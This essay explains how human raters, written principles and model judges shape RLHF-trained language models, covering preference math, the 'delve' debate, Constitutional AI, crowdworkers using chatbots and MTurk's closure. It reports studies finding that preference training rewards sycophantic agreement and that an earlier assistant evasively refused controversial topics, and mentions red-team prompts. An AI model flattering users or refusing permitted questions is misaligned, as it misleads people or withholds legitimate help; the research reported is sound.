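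Before-and-after comparisons can't show how much of a change the raters caused, because between the two tests a developer adds example answers, chooses prompts, writes instructions, hires people and filters their choices. In the OpenAI comparison, davinci also may not be the exact model that OpenAI tuned to make text-davinci-003. All the models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about the models of 2026. More recent research has studied vocabulary in a newer Llama model and flattery in newer comparison data.

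### When two groups disagree

Suppose raters' backgrounds do affect their choices. Group A prefers answer X 90% of the time, and group B prefers answer Y 90% of the time. If A supplies 70% of the comparisons, X wins

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$$

of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits this by giving X a lead of

$$r_X - r_Y = \ln\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 0.66$$

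If B supplies 70% instead, Y gets the same lead, even though no rater has changed their mind. The division of the work can depend on something as incidental as piece rates, as it did at Anthropic.

A language model that only tried to maximize the score would write X every time. It would suit group A in 90% of cases and group B in 10%. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best balance between the score and that penalty is

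$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(Y)} \times e^{(r_X - r_Y)/\beta}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the model's earlier training, and the last term comes from the raters. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model writes X 66% of the time, the same as X's share of the comparisons. If β is 0.1 instead, it writes X 99.9% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore make a model give one answer almost every time even though its raters were divided, which may be part of what happened to text-davinci-003.

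The formula also shows that pretraining can outweigh raters' preferences. If the starting model was nine times as likely to write Y as X, and β is 1, the tuned model still writes Y about 82% of the time, although most raters preferred X.

Copying the raters' mix of opinions isn't obviously better than always giving the majority's answer. If users are divided in the same way as raters, a model that always writes X gives 66% of them the answer they prefer. A model that writes X 66% of the time and Y the rest does so for only 55%, though it raises group B's share from 10% to 37%. The argument for the majority answer depends on the raters being like the users. If group A did 70% of the rating but makes up 30% of the users, a model that always writes X gives only 34% of users the answer they prefer.

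A model could satisfy 90% of each group if it could tell which group a person belonged to, or ask. An ordinary reward model can't learn to do this from the comparisons alone, because its input doesn't include who made them.

#### More than two answers

Averaging has less obvious effects when there are more than two possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

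Say that 60% of raters rank three replies P, Q, R, and the other 40% rank them Q, R, P.

| Reply | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores Q highest, although most raters prefer P to either alternative. P would have scored higher if raters had seen only P and Q, but adding R, which everyone likes less than Q, puts Q ahead. Which answers a developer shows can therefore affect the result even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

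P's supporters could also make P win by falsely claiming to prefer R to Q, which would lower Q's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though a rater who doesn't know which answers others will see would find it hard to exploit the incentive.

The comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Its average value is 1.2 points per user, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no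 method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that if strong feelings were given more weight, a small group with extreme preferences could dominate.

Training is only partly like an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work on this subject, notes that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, many of them close variants, and the model changes while the developer is still collecting comparisons.

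One partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range may mean that raters disagreed or that the standards they applied conflicted. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, using prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. When they ranked answers by average score, one version of the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. Ranking by the low end of the range reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

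### What most raters reward

Disagreement isn't the only problem. Where raters share a weakness, averaging preserves it, and replacing one group with another may not help.

A confident tone can bias raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers asked people to judge answers generated with different degrees of assertiveness, and people preferred the more assertive ones. Tone also affected how they marked errors, so asking raters to check facts separately from overall quality doesn't fully remove this bias. When judging overall quality, they gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

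A model may also learn from raters' choices to agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had published. It described each pair of replies by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how well each feature predicted the worker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Workers also favoured truthful replies.

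Anthropic's set-up may have strengthened this effect. Its workers rated replies to messages they had written themselves, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had less reason to feel flattered.

Later research makes the effect look smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's comparisons alongside two other collections, Meta's Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on this measure, and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where it was right to agree. If a user correctly says that the Earth is round, the model should agree, so a count that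 treats all agreement as flattery will be too high.

Long answers are harder to attribute to raters alone. Ryan and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023) as finding that RLHF makes answers longer. PRISM's international participants also preferred longer answers, so the preference isn't confined to one workforce. But training can exaggerate it, as OpenAI found when its summarization reward model favoured length more than people did.

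Time pressure might explain all three preferences, since a confident tone, a familiar opinion and a long answer are quicker to notice than a factual error. This is a guess, because none of the findings above comes from comparing hurried raters with unhurried ones.

### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

Between 2020 and 2024, the word "delves" became almost 70 times as common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, rising from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. Researchers were evidently writing with ChatGPT, which used the word far more often than people did. The journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in a 2024 article about outsourced labour in Africa. According to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), he suggested that such words are more common in the varieties of English spoken by the people who supplied the feedback, such as Nigerian English.

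Nigerian or other African raters could explain ChatGPT's use of "delve" only if they supplied much of its feedback, use the word more than other English speakers, and rewarded or wrote answers that contained it. OpenAI hasn't published who rated ChatGPT. The largest groups in its survey of InstructGPT raters were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Sama's workers in Kenya did work on ChatGPT, but they labelled toxic passages for a filter and didn't choose between answers.

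Juzek and Ward tested whether the words ChatGPT overuses are regional. They searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, for "delve" and 20 other overused words and word forms, and found no variety of English in which these were especially common.

This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation. The collection has only about a million words from most countries, and "delve" appears about twice per million words in ordinary English news. If Nigerians used it twice as often as everyone else, a search might turn up four examples instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

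Juzek and Ward then had 201 people in India, recruited through Prolific, choose between pairs of scientific abstracts. One abstract in each test pair contained several of the overused words and the other contained none. Overall, people showed no significant preference, but when "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated the word with ChatGPT and distrusted it. It is hard to tell from a 2024 study what raters thought of "delve" before ChatGPT made it notorious.

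#### A small preference for other words

A year later the same researchers ran a larger test, described in Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on instructions and human feedback, and had both continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often and "underscore" 29 times as often.

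Next they generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired those that had the most such words with those that had the fewest. They recruited 400 people on Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforces that technology companies often hire. Participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, a preference unlikely to be due to chance.

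A preference this small could still have a visible effect. It corresponds to a score lead of about 0.1, and if β is 0.1, training would turn an even split between the two versions into 72 to 28. That is still much smaller than an 80-fold increase in one word. Training on example answers may also have contributed, since Meta said models generated most of the data it used to tune Llama 3, and Llama could have picked up some of its vocabulary from other models' writing. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other kinds of training lead to overused words.

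Their experiment supports the idea that raters' tastes affect a model's vocabulary, but not the claim about Africa. They removed every abstract containing "delve" before the test because of the backlash against the word. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the raters' location mattered. People in Ohio or Yorkshire might also have preferred the same abstracts 52.4% of the time.

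Juzek and Ward also speculate in the 2024 paper that underpaid raters in a hurry might treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Their later experiment doesn't show this either. Participants were paid an average of $15 an hour, and the researchers excluded 187 of the 400, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The preference appeared among the remaining, more careful participants. Comparing their choices with those of the excluded participants would have been a simple first test of the theory.

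The vocabulary also changed between models. In abstracts written by GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" was an eighth as common as in those by ChatGPT-3.5, while "underscores" was 17 times as common. OpenAI may have discouraged "delves", or raters may have grown tired of it. If regional English were the main cause, the increase in "underscores" would need a separate explanation.

Claims about other habits of style have the same gap in their evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' overuse of emphatic correction, in which a sentence rejects one description to introduce another. It describes RLHF as probably the decisive cause, with the caveat that its measurements can't settle this because they don't include a model from before that training.

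### Do instructions matter more than identity?

Developers tell raters what to reward, and on many questions these instructions could matter more than where the raters come from. Chalkidis found that all six model families he reviewed shared the broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Companies with different suppliers and workforces could end up with similar models because they gave similar instructions.

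Some of the best evidence on instructions comes from Anthropic's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on workers' choices for helpfulness and another on choices for harmlessness, then tested both on the trick prompts described earlier. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so only 3.7% of the time. No difference between groups of raters in PRISM or the other studies is nearly this large. The workers came from the same two platforms, and many probably did both tasks, but the instructions weren't the only difference. The conversations were about different things, and the select group did more of the helpfulness work.

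Similarly, researchers on OpenAI's summarization project agreed much more often after they had discussed the comparisons. Lodoen and Orchard cite research by Parmar and colleagues, who found that people who write or label data can pick up patterns from the instructions, and that tests built from such data may then overstate a model's performance.

Against this, González Barman and colleagues argue that a person's social position affects what they notice and value, and that a lack of diversity among raters is a large part of why models give one-sided answers. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it by training models on ratings from different groups. PRISM does show that people from different backgrounds rate answers differently, but its participants had no guidelines, so their own tastes could affect their ratings more.

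The two views are easier to reconcile when the instructions are specific. A rule to mark down invented web links leaves little room for a rater's nationality to affect the rating. "Choose the less harmful answer" leaves much more, and Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Chalkidis also found that developers rarely say which aim takes priority when two conflict. If their private instructions don't specify this either, raters have to decide for themselves whether a blunt answer about religion is honest or hurtful, and their backgrounds are most likely to matter on such questions.

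An experiment could separate the effects of raters' backgrounds and instructions. Researchers would recruit two groups with different backgrounds, give half of each group one set of instructions and half another, and show everyone the same answers. They would then train four copies of the same starting model, one on the choices from each half. Comparing copies trained under the same instructions would measure the effect of background, and comparing copies trained on the same group would measure the effect of instructions. A university could afford the ratings at the £9 an hour that PRISM paid.

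## Replacing crowd judgements with model judgements and specialists, 2022 to 2026

If instructions shape a model as much as the people who follow them, a developer might give the instructions to another model instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant to avoid harm using 16 written principles and no human labels of which replies were harmful.

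### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic started with a model tuned only for helpfulness, using workers' choices, so it tended to help with harmful requests too. The researchers gave it prompts from the red-teaming project, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. They told the model to point out what was harmful in its reply, then rewrite it. The new reply included a warning that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The model went through this cycle four times per prompt, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic then trained an untuned language model to imitate the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful answers.

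In the second stage, this retrained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Anthropic gave a separate model, the judge, the conversation, one principle and both replies, labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic trained the reward model on the probability the judge gave each letter, where it had previously used a worker's choice. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

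A probability carries more information than a click. If the judge gives A a probability of p, the loss for that pair is

$$\text{loss} = -p \log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where P(A) is the reward model's own prediction that A wins. The loss is smallest when P(A) equals p, which means a score lead of ln(p/(1−p)). A judge that is 60% sure of A calls for a lead of 0.41, and one that is 99% sure calls for 4.6. When the researchers had the judge reason in writing before it chose, it was nearly always close to certain, and the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. They got better results by forcing the judge's probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, so that no pair called for a lead above 0.41.

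Anthropic still relied on people for much of the work.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the less harmful reply | A model: 182,831 comparisons |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | Mainly MTurk and Upwork workers: 135,296 comparisons |
| Writing prompts meant to provoke harm | Workers: 42,496; a model: 140,335 |
| Comparing the trained models | Surge AI workers: about 18,400 comparisons |

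The last row also improves the evidence about Anthropic's suppliers. In it, Anthropic's researchers say that Surge AI's workers did the testing, whereas Surge AI's case study was a vendor's claim.

People had less influence over the prompts than the table suggests. Anthropic added nearly a million model-written prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, so people had written only about 14% of the total used there.

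### Whose values the principles carry

The researchers wrote all 16 principles themselves, in a way they called fairly ad hoc. They thought a wider group should redo them, and Anthropic later experimented with principles from the public.

The researchers wrote principles for the new assistant, which let them override a preference that workers had taught the previous one. Workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and the previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. Bai and colleagues think their own instructions may have contributed, because they had asked workers to pick the more harmful reply at each turn. They wanted the new assistant to explain its objections instead of avoiding the subject.

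Surge AI's workers preferred the new assistant to one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harmlessness. But Anthropic had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, an instruction that the people who made the older labels never received. The test shows that a model could follow Anthropic's current standard more closely than the old labels did, but not that a model is a better judge than people with the same guidance.

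Principles are also quicker to change. After too much training, the assistant began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. With human raters, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new comparisons.

Sixteen sentences can't settle every case, though. The judge model still has to infer what a wise or ethical person would say, which it learned mostly from its original training text. The people who wrote that text therefore influenced some of the judgements once left to raters' discretion, and no developer screened or surveyed them. In the version with written reasoning, Anthropic had already tuned the judge on workers' helpfulness choices, so those workers had some indirect influence on harmlessness too.

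Before relying on a model's judgement, Anthropic's researchers tested it on 438 pairs of replies. They had written the pairs and decided the right answers themselves, so the test measured how well each model agreed with them. The largest models did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Raters still decided what counted as helpful and, within their instructions, which assistant they preferred. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually do without human labels for helpfulness too. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that few people have observed.

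### Raters who ask a chatbot

Anthropic knew when a model had made its judgements, but a client who buys human work may not know when a model has done it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words, a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

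To detect this, the researchers trained a classifier on 144 texts by people, mostly summaries from a 2019 MTurk study, and 320 by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the texts held back from training. They built their own because general-purpose detectors did badly, with one catching only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The study used 46 summaries from 44 workers. The range of 33% to 46% comes from two cut-offs, not a margin of error. The classifier put the chance of machine writing above 98% for 15 summaries and above 50% for 21. Because the sample was small, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

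The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had only copied phrases from the abstract. Pasted text that shared little with the abstract was more suspicious, and the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 summaries that contained it. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full. This is weak evidence that it rarely flags human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human text in ten would still pass all five 59% of the time.

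A larger follow-up on Prolific gave a similar result. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 participants had used a model for the same task. In a second experiment with 720 people, use fell from about 28% to 16% when they both directly asked people not to use a model and made copying harder. Prolific is a listed affiliation on the paper and has an interest in showing that clients can reduce the problem.

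Asking people afterwards was less useful. Of 31 people who showed strong signs of using a language model, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in pieces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

Ordinary quality checks might not catch these workers either. Summaries that the classifier flagged kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the rest, so a vendor that rewards thorough work could favour the workers who submitted them. The flagged summaries were also much more alike, so a client who wanted to know how different people would summarize a text would lose some of that variety.

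Both experiments were about writing, and neither tested whether raters let a chatbot choose between two answers. Clicking on an answer takes little effort, so there is less to gain, although a long technical comparison might be tempting. If raters did this often, the developer would be buying AI feedback without knowing which model gave it or on what principles. Suppose people are evenly split between answers X and Y, but 30% of raters pass the choice to a chatbot that picks X 90% of the time. X would then win

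$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 62\%$$

of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn a preference that people don't have.

The risk is small for the early datasets because OpenAI collected its InstructGPT rankings, and Anthropic its MTurk and Upwork comparisons, before ChatGPT came out. The risk is greater for written work that vendors have sold since then, including demonstrations, prompts and explanations of a choice.

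### The end of Mechanical Turk

News reports on MTurk's closure in 2026 repeated the higher estimate. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reported that as many as 46% of MTurk workers used AI models to complete tasks, a broad generalization from 44 people doing one task.

Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, and at first said existing customers could keep using it but would get no new features. On 25 August it announced that MTurk would close on 30 September. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Amazon sent an email two days later.

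MTurk closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's website. Requesters had until 30 October to approve work and pay bonuses, and transaction records remain available until 28 January 2027 (AlternativeTo, *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026*, 2026).

Amazon said it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close MTurk "following an assessment", but it didn't say what the assessment found. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organizer with Turkopticon, said MTurk had been in decline, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). She said Amazon seemed to put fewer resources into improving it as competitors appeared, and that many workers had moved to other platforms.

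Language models can now do many of the tasks that requesters used to post, which probably reduced demand too, but Amazon didn't mention this. The closure is also weak evidence about demand for human feedback, because leading developers had largely switched to other providers. Anthropic, for example, was already using Surge AI's workers for its tests in 2022.

It isn't clear how many people lost income. Kauffman writes of hundreds of thousands of workers in more than 200 countries, and Amazon once claimed more than 500,000. Difallah and colleagues made a much lower estimate of more than 100,000 for 2015 to 2017, and the number had probably fallen since. Pawloski said in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI* that some people still worked on MTurk nearly full time. The article also reports that some insurance and travel companies were hurrying to find a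 replacement.

Workers who left MTurk for another platform couldn't count on finding equivalent work. Their high approval ratings and Masters qualifications didn't automatically carry over. Prolific limits how many people it admits, and the fastest-growing vendors want lawyers and programmers.

### Specialists and rubrics

As models improved, ordinary raters could no longer easily tell which of two legal analyses or computer programs was better, so vendors began to recruit specialists who could. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring service, pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to evaluate models. Snorkel AI, which used to sell software, has sold finished data since 2025. It draws on tens of thousands of specialists in fields such as programming, law and medicine, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

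These specialists often design tests instead of judging the answers. At Snorkel they write scenarios, tasks and scoring rubrics, while models do much of the checking.

A rubric is a list of things a good answer to one task should contain, usually with points for each. If criterion i is worth w_i points, and c_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a simple score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

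Suppose a lawyer writes a task about whether a client can still sue over a broken contract. The rubric gives 5 points for finding the correct deadline, 3 for citing the right statute and 2 for pointing out that a key date is missing. An answer that gives the correct deadline and points out the missing date, but cites the wrong statute, earns 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7.

A preference comparison would record only that this answer beat another one, not by how much or why. The rubric scores a single answer and shows what the answer got wrong. A developer can also use the same rubric on thousands of new answers without going back to the lawyer, whereas a reward model has to predict how a rater would have judged them.

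A person or a model must still judge whether each criterion is met. When a model judges, the result is a form of AI feedback, and the rubric works like one of Anthropic's principles, but written for a single task.

A rubric covers only what its author included, while a rater comparing two answers can object to any problem, even one nobody foresaw. If the lawyer forgot to ask for plain language, an unreadable answer could get full marks, and training would not discourage it. The points are also a matter of judgement, and another lawyer might give the missing date 5 points because the whole case depends on it.

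Rubrics also give individual contributors more influence. Anthropic's workers made 160,000 comparisons in total, and training averaged each worker's judgements with everyone else's. A single lawyer's rubric can decide the score of every answer to a task, with no averaging unless several lawyers work on it.

Simulated workplaces apply the same idea to longer jobs. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to a funding announcement by Mercor's chief executive (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). An agent might have to enter an invoice in a copy of an accounting program, and software could then check whether the right amount reached the right account. Nobody needs to compare two attempts, but someone who knows accounting has to choose realistic tasks and define what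 counts as success.

### What the vendors earn

Reported revenue has grown quickly, but the figures measure different things.

| Company | Revenue | Period | Share paid to the people who do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | Annualized, June 2026 | 60% to 70% |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year | Annualized, September 2026 | Not reported |
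| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Not reported |

The half-year figure for Mercor comes from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. An annualized figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's revenue averaged about $102 million a month over the half-year but was about $167 million in June, so the half-year and annualized figures are consistent for a company growing that fast.

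Mercor's figures include money that it passes on to contractors. Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, and at that margin it would keep about $660 million of the $2 billion. Snorkel says it sells data products and doesn't charge for labour, but its revenue still has to cover what it pays specialists. Its $350 million therefore can't be compared directly with either Mercor's $2 billion or the $660 million. The Surge AI figure comes from Contrary Research, is two years old and has no breakdown.

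Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Foody writes that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Split equally among five million people, $4 million is 80 cents each per day. Most of the network must be doing little or no paid work, so these figures don't show what an active specialist earns.

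### Fewer raters or different ones

Developers are spending more on human work, even though models now make many of the judgements. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Mercor alone paid contractors about $410 million in those six months, two-thirds of its $614 million revenue. All of the preference comparisons for Llama 2 cost an estimated $25 million. OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers after Mercor's data breach in March, according to Outlook Business, but Meta suspended its work with the company.

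The number of people has probably also grown. Even if every contractor earned $100 an hour, $4 million a day would pay for 40,000 hours of work, enough for 5,000 people working eight hours each. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. But Mercor's contractors are spread over many clients and subjects, so only a few may influence a particular kind of answer.

There is less evidence about what ordinary raters still do for the leading models. Neither Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 nor Prolific's account of its work for leading laboratories shows how much these raters do. Lambert doesn't say whether specialists or other people make the comparisons that laboratories still value.

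Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will have "some human input in the foreseeable future" and will also need automated methods. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells both, but it fits what Anthropic did in 2022, when people wrote the principles and a model applied them 182,831 times.

Under Anthropic's method, its own staff now decide what counts as harmful, while specialists who write rubrics decide what counts as correct in their fields. Ordinary raters are still well placed to judge whether an answer is clear or useful to someone without specialist training. A doctor can check a diagnosis, for example, but may not notice that a patient wouldn't understand the explanation.
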